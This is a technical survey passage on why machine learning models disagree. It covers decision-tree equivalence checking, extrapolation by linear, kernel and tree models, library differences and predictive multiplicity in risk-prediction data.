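Sometimes the aim is to show that a smaller or rewritten model gives the same label as the original for every input. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) does this for two decision trees by comparing each root-to-leaf path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different label. If some input satisfies the tests on both paths, the trees disagree on that input. If no pair of paths with different labels shares an input, the trees agree everywhere. This is the same check for overlapping leaves, but with labels instead of scores.

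Their Python program took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes and 469 seconds for trees with 6,003. Five times as many nodes took about 125 times as long, which matches the cubic upper limit they derive. An earlier method by McTavish and colleagues reduces each tree to a shortest logical formula and compares the formulas. On a 45-node tree designed to be hard for that method, its formula program was still running after 150,000 seconds.

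The problem is harder for ensembles, because even comparing an ensemble with a model that always gives the negative label means deciding whether the ensemble labels any input positive, which Kantchelian and colleagues proved NP-complete. Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *Free Lunch in the Forest*, nevertheless solve the problem for many real ensembles. They remove trees from an ensemble and reweight the rest, then use a mixed-integer program to look for an input where the label has changed. For each pair of labels $y$ and $c$, the program maximises the smaller ensemble's score for $c$ minus its score for $y$, over inputs that the original ensemble labels $y$. If the maximum is positive, the input that attains it is a counterexample, and they add it to the inputs on which the next version must match the original. When the program finds no counterexample for any pair, the two ensembles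 are equivalent.

On the FICO data, this reduced a boosted ensemble of 1,000 small trees to 18 in about 24 minutes, with about 25 rounds of search. On a dataset of house prices, it took seven and a half hours and left 151 trees. The proof has a small numerical gap because solvers can't handle strict inequalities, so the original ensemble's winning label has to lead by at least a small constant $\varepsilon$. The search could miss a disagreement where the lead is smaller, unless $\varepsilon$ is small enough for that ensemble.

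Comparing two models' accuracies can understate how often they disagree. When Emine and colleagues reduced ensembles of 100 trees to the same size with an older pruning method, average test accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points, from 85.6% to 81.7%, but the label changed for 12.4% of the test cases.

Requiring the two ensembles to agree everywhere means preserving details of the boundary where data hardly ever occur. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) therefore requires agreement only in a region that contains most of the data. It fits a simple probability model in which each feature depends on at most one other, and gives less probable inputs higher scores. It then uses separate calibration cases to set the highest score allowed in the region. With 99 cases and a target of 95%, this limit is the 95th smallest score. A new case from the same distribution falls inside the region with at least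 95% probability, and there the two ensembles provably agree.

In a two-dimensional example, Yajima and Matsui's method reduced 30 trees to 4, while requiring agreement everywhere left 11. The 95% guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. The method produces a smaller model by giving up agreement on unusual inputs, which are the inputs Wei and colleagues most want to check. Which certification set is better depends on whether the purpose is to save computing time or to prevent a rare but harmful output.

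### Describing the difference

A list of counterexamples can be hard to read. The disagreement between two trees can be summarized exactly as the boxes where their labels differ, each described by a few thresholds. *An Approach to Evaluating Learning Algorithms for Decision Trees* (2020) combines two trees into a "distinguishing tree" to test whether they are equivalent and estimate how much they differ. Wei and colleagues instead report the new model's highest and lowest scores within each leaf of the reference tree. When the reference tree has eight leaves, an expert can quickly see which kinds of applicant have large deviations.

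*VERBA* (2025) uses a language model to summarize where two models disagree. The language model receives a sample of inputs with both models' outputs and is prompted to give the ranges of feature values where the decision boundaries diverge. This can work for any pair of models, but the description can't be more complete than the sample, and a fluent sentence may state a range too broadly. One can test the description by drawing new inputs from the stated range and counting how often the models disagree.

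### What is missing for kernel machines

Wei and colleagues offer no method tailored to kernel machines, which leaves only black-box search. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list several kinds of model for which equivalence can be decided in polynomial time, including decision trees and certain decision diagrams, but not kernel machines.

A simple upper bound does follow from the feature-space argument in the previous section. If two machines use the same RBF kernel, both scores are linear in the same feature space, where every input has length 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

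$$|f(x) - f_0(x)| \leq \lVert w - w_0 \rVert + |b - b_0|$$

for every input. Take the machine with a positive support vector at 0 and a negative one at 2, and compare it with one whose negative support vector is at 3. With $\gamma = 1$, the bound is $\sqrt{2 - 2e^{-1}}$, or 1.12, while the true maximum is 0.73. Since neither machine's score ever exceeds 1 in size, a bound of 1.12 can't guarantee agreement at any input. The largest deviations occur near 1.73 and 3.27, where both machines give the negative label. The labels differ only between 1 and 1.5, so a search for the largest gap in score would miss the disagreement region entirely.

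One could get tighter bounds by applying Ranzato and Zanella's box calculations to the difference between the two scores, then splitting any box whose bounds are too wide. This would be practical for a few features, but halving each of 23 features once gives more than eight million boxes. One could also approximate the kernel machine with a tree ensemble, compare the ensemble with the reference, and add the largest approximation error. The bound on that error has to hold over the whole certification set, and Wei and colleagues point out that finding it may be no easier than solving the original problem.

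## Why do linear models, kernel machines and tree ensembles disagree?

Finding where two models deviate most doesn't explain why they differ. Models from different families differ partly because of their formulas. A model's formula determines how its score behaves where there are no training data, and which patterns it can fit in the data it has.

### Away from the training data

Suppose a training set has three cases with a single feature. The cases at 0 and 0.5 are negative, and the case at 1 is positive. A linear SVM puts its boundary at 0.75, midway between 0.5 and 1, and has the score $4(x - 0.75)$. A decision tree also splits at 0.75, and we write its labels as −1 and 1. The other two models are SVMs with a cubic kernel ($\gamma = r = 1$) and an RBF kernel ($\gamma = 4$). The table gives the models' scores.

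| $x$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Cubic kernel | −1.9 | −1 | 1 | 4.5 | 28 |
| RBF kernel | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.41 | −0.18 |
| Tree | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four models label the training cases correctly, and between 0 and 1 their labels differ only from 0.74 to 0.79. At 3, the RBF machine gives the negative label and the others give the positive one. In regression, where the score is the prediction, all four would disagree at 3.

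If we move a distance $t$ from any input in the direction $u$, a linear score changes by $t\,(w \cdot u)$, so it rises or falls without limit as $t$ grows, unless $u$ is parallel to the decision boundary. This is why a logistic model often gives its most extreme probabilities where there is no training data.

An RBF machine's score returns to its constant $b$. If the nearest support vector is at a distance $R$, then

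$$|s(x) - b| \leq e^{-\gamma R^2} \sum_i \alpha_i$$

In the example, the weights add up to 3.3 and $b$ is −0.18. At $x = 3$, the nearest support vector is 2 units away, so the score is within a millionth of $b$. The predicted label changes back to negative at $x = 1.74$, although the nearest training case is positive. If we swapped the training labels, $b$ would be 0.18 and every remote input would get the positive label. When $b$ is 0, all remote inputs are prediction-risky.

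$\gamma$ determines how far an input must be from the training cases to count as remote. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and the same three training cases, the score at $x = 3$ is 5.5, close to the linear model's, and it does not fall to about 0.007 until $x = 10$.

A polynomial kernel's score follows its highest power. At a distance $t$ from the origin in the direction $u$, the term that eventually dominates is

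$$(\gamma t)^d \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (x_i \cdot u)^d$$

This term has opposite signs in opposite directions if the degree $d$ is odd, and the same sign if $d$ is even. In the example, the cubic machine scores −6.8 at −3, while a quadratic machine trained on the same cases scores 4.8. The quadratic machine therefore labels this input positive, even though the nearest training cases are all negative.

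These formulas may explain why the two SVMs that Kıral and colleagues trained on concentric rings disagree near the empty centre. A cubic score fitted to symmetric rings depends mostly on the squared distance from the centre, so the centre probably gets the inner ring's label. The RBF score can drop back towards $b$ there, and Kıral and colleagues found an unexpected ring-shaped boundary around the centre.

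*Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) explains that when an input lies beyond the training range of a feature, a tree ensemble places it in the last cell along that feature and gives it the value learned at the edge. An applicant with an income of ten million therefore gets the same score as one with the highest income in the training data, if nothing else differs. Logistic regression keeps adding to the score as the feature increases. This difference may contribute to its disagreement with XGBoost on the FICO data, where the search produced many applicants who had gone unusually long without opening an account.

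Tree predictions are flat outside the training range because each leaf predicts a constant, but trees can be built without constant leaves. *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) fits linear functions inside a tree and has to cut off predictions outside the training range to keep them from becoming extreme. In *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024), trees produce the parameters of a forecasting model instead of the forecast. The parameters are still constant within each box of the input space, but the forecasts can go beyond the range of the training data.

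### Which family extrapolates best?

None of these model types is always the most accurate outside the range of the training data. *High-Tc superconductor candidates proposed by machine learning* (2024) compares ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights), a kernel method and XGBoost (a tree ensemble). The kernel method and XGBoost fit the training set better, but the paper uses ridge regression because it might predict values beyond those in the training set. This helps only if the trend continues. If the true curve levels off, the tree ensemble will do better.

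Kernel machines are the hardest to generalise about. In the one-dimensional examples of *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020), linear regression continues a linear trend, while the result for support vector regression depends on its parameter settings. *Reproducing kernel methods for machine learning, PDEs, and statistics* (2024) compares several models on inputs just outside the training range. A periodic kernel did better than a decision tree, a random forest and support vector regression with an RBF kernel. The monograph presents this as a way to run such tests and does not claim that periodic kernels are better, but the comparison does show that two kernel methods can extrapolate very differently.

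A Gaussian process is a kernel method that returns a distribution of possible outputs, so its uncertainty can show when it is extrapolating. Far from the data, its average prediction returns to a value chosen in advance, much as an RBF score returns to $b$, but its uncertainty grows. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) puts Gaussian processes in the leaves of a tree to avoid both the flat predictions of constant leaves and the overconfidence of linear models.

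### Inside the training data

Even where data are plentiful, the families can disagree because they draw boundaries of different shapes. Suppose the true boundary in the unit square is the diagonal $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. A linear model can match it exactly, but a tree can only approximate it with a staircase because each test involves one feature. If the tree cuts the square into $n$ vertical strips and splits each one at the best height, it has $2n$ leaves and disagrees with the linear model on $1/(4n)$ of the square, which is 5% with 10 leaves and 2.5% with 20.

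Suppose an input is positive only if both features exceed 0.5. A tree can get this right with two tests. The best line at 45 degrees to the axes, $x_1 + x_2 = 4/3$, is wrong on a twelfth of the square. An RBF machine can come close to the boundary in either example, but its smooth score usually rounds off the corner here. The models disagree in both examples, and which one is right depends on the pattern in the data.

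An interaction is a pattern in which the effect of one feature depends on another. The simplest example has a positive label when exactly one of two yes/no features is on. No linear model can reproduce it, because every linear score satisfies

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

The pattern requires both scores on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, so the two sums can't be equal. A linear model must therefore mislabel at least one of the four combinations. If all four are equally common, it disagrees on at least a quarter of the cases with any model that has learned the pattern.

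A tree of depth two can represent this pattern, and so can an RBF or cubic kernel. An ensemble of stumps can't, because each stump tests only one feature. The ensemble's score is therefore a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, and any such sum satisfies the same equation. So the depth setting determines whether a tree ensemble shares this limitation with linear models. A linear model can also represent the pattern if we add the product $x_1 x_2$ as a third feature.

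### Can one recognise a family from its answers?

If these shapes are distinctive, querying a model should be enough to tell which family produced it. *Cracking black-box models* tests this with 11 kinds of model, each represented by one algorithm. They include a random forest, a decision tree, an SVM with an RBF kernel, three linear methods, a neural network and nearest neighbours, which labels an input by the most similar training cases. The paper trains each algorithm on 25 datasets, giving 275 models to identify.

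For each of these models, the experiment generated 100 random inputs per feature and recorded the model's predictions. It drew every numerical feature uniformly between its smallest and largest values, independently of the others. It then trained a new model of each of the 11 kinds on these inputs and predictions, and compared it with the original on a second set of random inputs. It measured agreement on labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and on probabilities with the average absolute difference.

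Picking the kind of model that agreed best with the original correctly identified the original's kind about 31% of the time, compared with about 9% for guessing. The result was about the same whether the comparison used labels or probabilities. Mistakes happen partly because a flexible model can imitate a simpler one. With labels only, 10 of the 25 decision trees were mistaken for random forests, while only 3 forests were mistaken for trees.

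The second method used all 11 agreement values together. A random forest learned from 24 of the datasets which pattern of agreement goes with which kind of model, then identified the models from the remaining dataset. It was right 40.7% of the time with labels, 45.5% with probabilities and 50.5% with both.

That last figure makes the families sound more alike than they are, because many errors confuse close relatives. Grouping the published results by family gives:

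| True model | Called tree or forest | Called RBF SVM | Called linear | Called something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (25) | 16 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Decision tree (25) | 13 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| RBF SVM (25) | 4 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Three linear methods (75) | 1 | 0 | 57 | 17 |

Here "linear" covers logistic regression, a regularised generalised linear model and partial least squares. The method almost never confused linear models with trees or forests, and it never confused them with RBF SVMs. It most often mistook the SVMs for nearest neighbours (7 cases), which makes sense, since both rely on similarity to training cases.

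Two features of the design made the task easier. Uniform queries put many inputs in regions with little training data, where, according to the study, families should differ most. The models trained on the answers also used the same algorithms as the originals. Because each family was represented by a single algorithm, the experiment can't show whether the method recognises kernel machines in general or only RBF SVMs with similar settings. It might well assign an SVM with a cubic kernel to another family.

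### House prices

Kıral and colleagues compare linear regression with support vector regression (SVR), the version of the SVM that predicts a number. They trained both models on a dataset of 535 houses with 12 features, such as lot size and the numbers of rooms and storeys. They then sampled inputs with their regression guidance function, $\exp(-(y_1 - y_2)^2)$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the models' predicted prices. They suggest that the models disagree because they make different assumptions about how features interact.

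Extrapolation could produce the same disagreement. If the SVR uses an RBF kernel, an invented house with the largest lot and the most rooms and storeys may be far from every real house. The SVR's prediction then moves back towards $b$, while linear regression adds up the effects of all the features and predicts a very high price. One could separate the two explanations by checking whether the models also disagree on houses close to real ones.

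The scale of the prices also matters. In SVR, the setting $C$ limits each training case's weight to between $-C$ and $C$, so with an RBF kernel and $n$ training cases, every prediction lies within $nC$ of the intercept $b$. If $C = 1$ (scikit-learn's default), a model trained on 400 houses can't predict a price more than 400 currency units from $b$. With prices in the millions, it would predict almost the same price for every house and disagree with linear regression almost everywhere. That disagreement wouldn't be evidence about kernel machines in general, because rescaling the prices or raising $C$ would remove the limit.

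The guidance function has a similar problem. It falls from 1 to 0.0001 when the predictions are 3 units apart. If the unit is a dollar, a gap of three dollars gives practically the same value as a gap of a million. If prices are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a gap of a tenth of the whole range lowers the function only to 0.99. At a temperature of 0.1, the sampler would favour a house with that gap over one with no gap by just 10%. For regression, Kıral and colleagues also describe a version that divides the gap by a chosen scale, which would let the researcher decide here what counts as a large gap.

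### Do inputs that fool one model fool another?

Older research looked for what the families have in common. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, altered images of handwritten digits so that one model would misclassify them, then checked whether other models did too. They were studying attacks in which someone builds a substitute for a model they can't inspect and uses it to find inputs that fool the original.

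The first experiment compared models of the same kind, each trained on one of five separate sets of 10,000 images. At least 94% of the images altered to fool one logistic regression also fooled the others. For neural networks, the share was at least 49%. SVMs, decision trees and nearest neighbours were somewhat more resistant.

Of the images made to fool logistic regression, 91.43% also fooled an SVM and 87.42% fooled a decision tree. The neural network was the most resistant, and between 0.82% and 38.27% of the images fooled it, depending on which model they were made for. For the decision tree, the range was 47.20% to 89.29%. Up to 44.14% of the images also fooled a vote among five different models.

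The first of these figures, 91%, measures transfer between two models that are both linear in the sense used here, because the SVM was linear. It therefore provides little evidence about kernel machines or about transfer between families.

The 87% for the decision tree does measure transfer between model families, but the changes to the images were large. Every pixel could change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary boosted trees that Chen and colleagues later tested on the same ten digits were fooled by changes averaging only 0.011. A single tree may be similarly fragile, and if so, changing each pixel by 0.25 could flip many of its labels regardless of which model the change was designed to fool. Random changes of the same size would have been a useful control. The images made to fool the decision tree can't be compared with the rest, because their total change was about a tenth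 as large.

A high transfer rate doesn't rule out disagreement. With ten possible digits, one model could classify an altered 3 as an 8 and another could classify it as a 5. Both are wrong, but the image is still model-contrastive because their predictions differ.

### Different explanations for the same label

Two models can also agree on a label for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) compared how models from different families attribute their predictions to features. The study trained XGBoost, two other gradient-boosting models, a random forest and logistic regression on 24 datasets. It ranked features using SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features according to how much each one contributed. It then compared the rankings for each pair of models, using only test cases that all five models labelled the same.

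The average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. For 200 people in the Adult Income data who got the same label from XGBoost and logistic regression, XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mainly on education, sex and age.

These results measure explanations, not labels, and by design they cover only cases outside the disagreement region. The study's one figure about labels is that all five models agreed on 68.3% of test cases on average. At least one model therefore differed on nearly a third of them, but we can't tell from this how often it was the logistic regression.

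Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions. In a linear model, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$w_j\,(x_j - \bar x_j)$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average. The value doesn't depend on any other feature. If income depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree model can credit education with more for an experienced person than for a beginner. A linear model must give both people the same value for education if they have the same amount of it.

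The paper says that virtually every real dataset with correlated features meets this condition, but features can be correlated without interacting. If the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$, there is no interaction, however strongly the two features are correlated.

The size of the gap also depends on the explanation method, so it isn't a fixed property of the model families. The study used an exact calculation for the trees and an approximation based on 1,000 samples for logistic regression. With LIME, the gap on five datasets was 0.078 instead of 0.261, though LIME fits a simple linear model around each case, which may hide some real differences.

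A separate experiment used identical training data to rule out training noise. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. The correlation of 1 is probably less informative than it looks, because XGBoost doesn't randomly subsample cases or features by default, so changing the seed may produce the same model. A better control would vary the settings or the training sample.

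### The same algorithm in different libraries

Before attributing a disagreement to the model family, we need to know how much two models of the same family disagree. Herbold and Tunkel (2022) provide a strict version of this control in *Differential testing for machine learning*. To find bugs, they trained the same algorithms on the same data in four libraries (scikit-learn, Weka, Spark MLlib and Caret), using settings that should be equivalent according to the documentation, and looked for differences between the libraries.

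The labels differed in 457 of 696 comparisons, so many that the method hardly worked for this purpose. The table shows the share of cases with different labels.

| Algorithm | Share of cases with different labels |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0, except about 3% on one test set |
| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | 0 to 4% |
| Linear SVM, most pairs | 1 to 11% |
| Linear SVM, Spark against the others | up to 44% |
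| RBF SVM, scikit-learn against Weka | 0 |
| RBF SVM, Caret against the others | 6 to 52% |
| Random forest, unlimited depth | up to 38% |
| Random forest, depth five | 0.7 to 40% |

For comparison, XGBoost and logistic regression disagreed on only 5.5% of the FICO test cases. This doesn't show that two forests generally differ more than two model families do, because Herbold and Tunkel's datasets were small, with 178 to 569 cases, half of them used for training. One dataset also had randomly assigned labels, so there was nothing to learn and any two forests could differ a lot. The highest figures may come from that dataset, as Spark's differences of 38% to 44% for the linear SVM certainly do. On the wine data, Spark's differences for the linear SVM were 12% to 16%.

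The figures for logistic regression are low because training it means minimising a function with a single minimum, so a good solver in any library should find nearly the same weights. A random forest depends on random samples of the data and features, and two correct implementations can draw different samples.

Linear SVMs have a precise mathematical definition, yet no two implementations gave the same labels. Herbold and Tunkel suggest possible reasons, including undocumented settings, shortcuts that save time or memory, and definitions that leave details open. They did not trace individual differences to their causes, which would have required studying the source code of all four libraries.

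Settings with similar names can also mean different things. scikit-learn's logistic regression takes the inverse of the penalty strength, while most of the other implementations take the strength itself. Herbold and Tunkel corrected for this. Someone who copied the number between them would get two models with different penalties and might attribute the resulting disagreement to the library.

Feature scaling can also make models disagree. For an RBF machine, doubling every feature before training is equivalent to using $4\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$. Decision trees are unaffected because they only use the order of the values. Linear models without a penalty give the same predictions after rescaling, but those with a penalty generally don't. Preparing the data differently for a tree ensemble and a kernel machine can therefore make them disagree for reasons that have little to do with either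 family.

### Which differences belong to the family?

A difference between models is due to the model family if no choice of settings removes it. If the features stay the same, the linear score's steady growth and its inability to represent interactions are family differences. The flat tails and axis-parallel steps of tree ensembles with constant leaves are also family differences.

Few of the differences involving kernel machines pass the test. With an RBF kernel, the score always approaches $b$ as the input moves away from the data, but $\gamma$ and the scaling of the features determine whether this happens just outside the data or far beyond any realistic input. With a polynomial kernel, the score doesn't approach $b$, so we have to specify the kernel when describing how a kernel machine behaves away from the data.

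The formulas show that a linear model and a tree ensemble must differ somewhere, but how often they disagree depends on the data, the settings and, for forests, chance. Attributing the 5.5% disagreement on FICO to the model families would also require training several XGBoost models with different settings and random subsamples, and several logistic regressions with different penalties. The difference between families would probably account for most of the 5.5% if two XGBoost models typically disagreed on 1% of applicants, but for little of it if they disagreed on 5%.

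## Does disagreement show that training data are missing?

Kıral and colleagues trained RBF and cubic SVMs on concentric rings. The models disagree near the centre, where there are no training data, so in this example disagreement indicates missing data. Calculations on an idealised version of the rings show how much this result depends on the models' settings.

### The hole in the rings

Suppose the inner ring has radius 1 and positive labels, the outer ring has radius 2 and negative labels, and training points cover both rings densely and evenly. By symmetry, the score depends only on the distance $t$ from the centre. An SVM that allows no training errors gives every inner point a score of 1 and every outer point a score of −1. With the cubic kernel $(x \cdot x' + 1)^3$, the score is

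$$s(t) = \frac{5}{3} - \frac{2}{3}t^2$$

The table compares it with two RBF machines.

| Distance from centre | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic kernel | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.17 | −1 | −9 |
| RBF kernel, $\gamma = 4$ | −0.17 | 0.38 | 1 | −0.22 | −1 | −0.34 |
| RBF kernel, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.56 |

With $\gamma = 4$, the score at the centre falls back towards the machine's constant, −0.34. The label is negative at the centre and changes to positive at a distance of 0.28, forming a boundary ring like the one Kıral and colleagues found. The cubic machine labels the whole disc positive, so the two machines disagree within 0.28 of the centre. They also disagree between 1.42 and 1.58, because they place the boundary between the rings differently.

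With $\gamma = 1$, the disagreement at the centre disappears, although the hole still contains no training data. Whether two models disagree in a gap depends on how each generalizes to it, so disagreement can reveal a gap with one pair of models but not with another.

### Disputed inputs with plenty of data

Models can also disagree where data are abundant. One cause is class overlap. Suppose 52% of the applicants with a certain combination of features repay their loans. Two lenders each have records of 101 such applicants, and each lender's model predicts the more common outcome in its records. Defaults outnumber repayments in about 34% of samples of this size, so the two models have a 45% chance of disagreeing on these applicants.

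With 10,001 records each, the models would almost never disagree, but they would still be wrong for 48% of these applicants, down from an average of 49.4%. More data of the same kind would remove most of the disagreement but barely improve the predictions. The lenders lack a feature that separates the people who repay from those who don't.

Models can also disagree because their family can't express the pattern. Linear models, for example, can't express a label that is positive when exactly one of two yes/no features is on. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example of this with 100 cases, 25 for each combination of the features. Four linear models tie for best, each mislabeling a different combination, and any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 cases. The same four would still be tied on a dataset a thousand times larger, and a decision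 tree that labels every case correctly would still disagree with each of them.

Neural networks can disagree simply because their training started from different random weights. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares networks with similar accuracy and finds that up to about 50% of test cases can get conflicting labels, mainly because of the initial weights. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that models can disagree even when they learn from the same dataset. Such disagreement doesn't show that the disputed cases lie in a region without training data, though one can still call it a lack of data in a weak sense, since the data left several solutions open.

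### Agreement where there are no data

The rings also show that training data can be missing without causing disagreement. There are no training points beyond the outer ring, yet all three machines label every input there negative. If the population contained a third ring of positive cases at radius 4, every machine would mislabel all of it, and a search for disagreement would find none there.

Tree ensembles are especially prone to agreeing where training data are missing, because their predictions stay flat outside the training range. In *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), Meyer and Pebesma compare the prediction intervals of a linear regression and a random forest. The linear model's interval widens with distance from the centre of the training data. The forest's interval, which is based on the spread of its individual trees' predictions, keeps the same width outside the training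 range. The trees agree as closely there as before, even though their predictions become highly unreliable.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that when models mostly agree on a case, they are usually right, but that they can also mostly agree on a wrong prediction. The paper attributes this to biases that the models share. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) counts such errors in an example with five models and three inputs. Comparing every pair of models on every input gives 30 comparisons. Both models are wrong and agree in 12 of them, and both are wrong and disagree in 7. Looking only at disagreements would miss 12 of the 19 comparisons in which both models are wrong.

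### Searching between training points

Renard and colleagues keep the search close to the data with an algorithm they call DIG (Discrepancy Intervals Generation). It works with any pool of classifiers and needs only their labels:

1. DIG joins each training point to its $k$ nearest eligible training points by straight segments. A pair is eligible if the models agree on both points but give the two points different labels, or if the models disagree on at least one of them.
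2. It queries every model at the midpoint of each segment and replaces the segment with its two halves. It repeats this for the halves whose ends still meet the condition in step 1.
3. After a chosen number of rounds, the part of an original segment on which the models disagree is a discrepancy interval.
4. For a new case, DIG reports whether the models disagree on it and returns the nearest intervals. For a loan applicant aged 38, for example, the explanation might be that the models disagree between the ages of 38 and 40.

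Consider the segment from an inner training point at distance 1 to the outer point directly behind it at distance 2. At the midpoint, 1.5, the cubic machine and the RBF machine with $\gamma = 4$ disagree. The next round tests 1.25 and 1.75, where they agree, so the interval narrows to the stretch between those two values. After five rounds it runs from 1.41 to 1.59, and the machines disagree on 84% of its length, compared with 16% of the original segment.

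The number of segments can double in each round, but it doesn't depend directly on the number of features. This makes DIG practical when there are too many features for a full grid.

Renard and colleagues tested DIG on five datasets, with pools of similarly accurate classifiers. In one test, a nearest-neighbour classifier used the points DIG had generated to predict which test cases the pool would disagree on. They scored these predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted disagreements that were correct and the share of actual disagreements that were predicted. In the other test, they measured the precision of the intervals, meaning the share of an interval's length on which the classifiers in the pool disagree.

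| Dataset | F1 score | Precision without halving | Precision with halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial) | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Boston housing | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Customer churn | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| News popularity | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The intervals DIG finds are accurate, but DIG is less reliable at predicting which new cases the models will disagree on. DIG scored 0.45 on the churn data. A competitor scored 0.50 by drawing points from an estimate of the data's density and using an automatic tool to choose the best classifier. When Renard and colleagues gave DIG's points to the same tool, the score rose to 0.59, which suggests that the nearest-neighbour step was the weak part.

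Neither test measures how well DIG finds disagreement in empty regions. The F1 score covers only test cases, and the precision covers only intervals DIG already found. On the rings, DIG could easily miss the hole. The machines agree that all the inner points have the same label, so DIG never searches a segment between two of them. A segment from an inner point to an outer one crosses the disputed disc only if the outer point is almost opposite, and to reach such a point DIG must link each inner point to more than 85% of the outer ring. With ten neighbours per point, as in the precision test, no segment would come near the centre. The F1 test used 500 neighbours on most datasets, enough to link every eligible pair in the smaller ones. Even so, no segment can leave the area that the training points enclose.

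In the Boston results, Renard and colleagues grouped the disputed points into five clusters, most of which overlapped. They had expected this, because most disagreement should lie between the two classes. The search also makes this result more likely, since it mainly follows segments from one class to the other.

One cluster, with a crime rate above 3, stood apart in repeated runs. Renard and colleagues describe this region of the input space as poorly covered by the training set and suggest collecting new cases there first. That description is doubtful if the figure is in the dataset's original units, because more than a quarter of the 506 areas have a crime rate above 3. But the features were rescaled before training, so 3 may mean three standard deviations above the average, which few areas would exceed. Either way, the researchers identified the gap by looking at coverage as well as disagreement.

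### Counting disputed predictions

Such pools disagreed on 10.64% to 28.81% of validation cases. These cases come from the same source as the training data, so the disagreement can't be limited to inputs that never occur.

Marx and colleagues call the existence of nearly equally accurate models with conflicting predictions *predictive multiplicity*. They start from a baseline classifier $h_0$, the most accurate one of its kind, and consider the set $S_\epsilon$ of all classifiers whose training error is at most $\epsilon$ higher. They then define two measures over the $n$ training cases:

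$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose label at least one competing model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share that any single competing model would change. In the example with four tied linear models, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

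For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues compute both with mixed-integer programs. To find the ambiguity, they take each person in turn and fit the most accurate classifier that gives that person the opposite label. If its error is within the tolerance, the person counts as ambiguous.

They applied this to eight datasets for predicting whether defendants or released prisoners would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On the COMPAS rearrest data, which cover 5,380 people, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The model with the largest discrepancy also changed the label of 15% of the people in the test set.

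Marx and colleagues measure multiplicity on the training points, so every disputed input in these figures is itself a training case. The disagreement therefore can't be explained simply by a region with no training data. Coverage could still be thin, since a person may be the only one with a particular combination of some 20 features. The baseline models had error rates of 31% to 38%, almost the same in training and testing, which suggests that the classes overlap heavily or that the data contain patterns a linear model can't express. The measures can't separate these two causes.

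Ambiguity can also differ sharply between groups. On the COMPAS data for violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people. This difference is a reason to look for gaps in what the dataset records about each group, but it isn't evidence of them.

A small pool of models can miss most of the multiplicity. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties to predict rearrest from the COMPAS data, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. Low disagreement among a few easily trained models is therefore weak evidence that the data determine the prediction.

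A change in predicted probability can matter even if the label stays the same. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts a case as ambiguous if a competing model would change its predicted risk by at least a chosen amount. Ambiguity is the share of such cases, which is also the share that would receive no prediction if a system declined to predict for all of them.

### Does noise increase disagreement?

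With two labels, two classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The share of disputed cases therefore can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, which gives Marx and colleagues the bound

$$\text{discrepancy} \leq 2R(h_0) + \epsilon$$

where $R(h_0)$ is the baseline's error rate. For the COMPAS rearrest data, the bound is 66%, so the observed 17% is far from the limit. A noisier task leaves more room for disagreement, and earlier research did find more multiplicity on tasks with more class overlap.

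*Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2025) compares slightly different versions of one dataset and finds the opposite. The results differ because the studies set different thresholds for which models are good enough. Suppose a model qualifies if its error is at most 15%. If the best possible error is 10%, models up to five points worse than the best qualify. If more overlap raises the best error to 14%, the margin shrinks to one point, so fewer models qualify and they can disagree less. In the earlier comparisons between tasks, the threshold depended on the task, so noise didn't reduce the number of qualifying models in this way.

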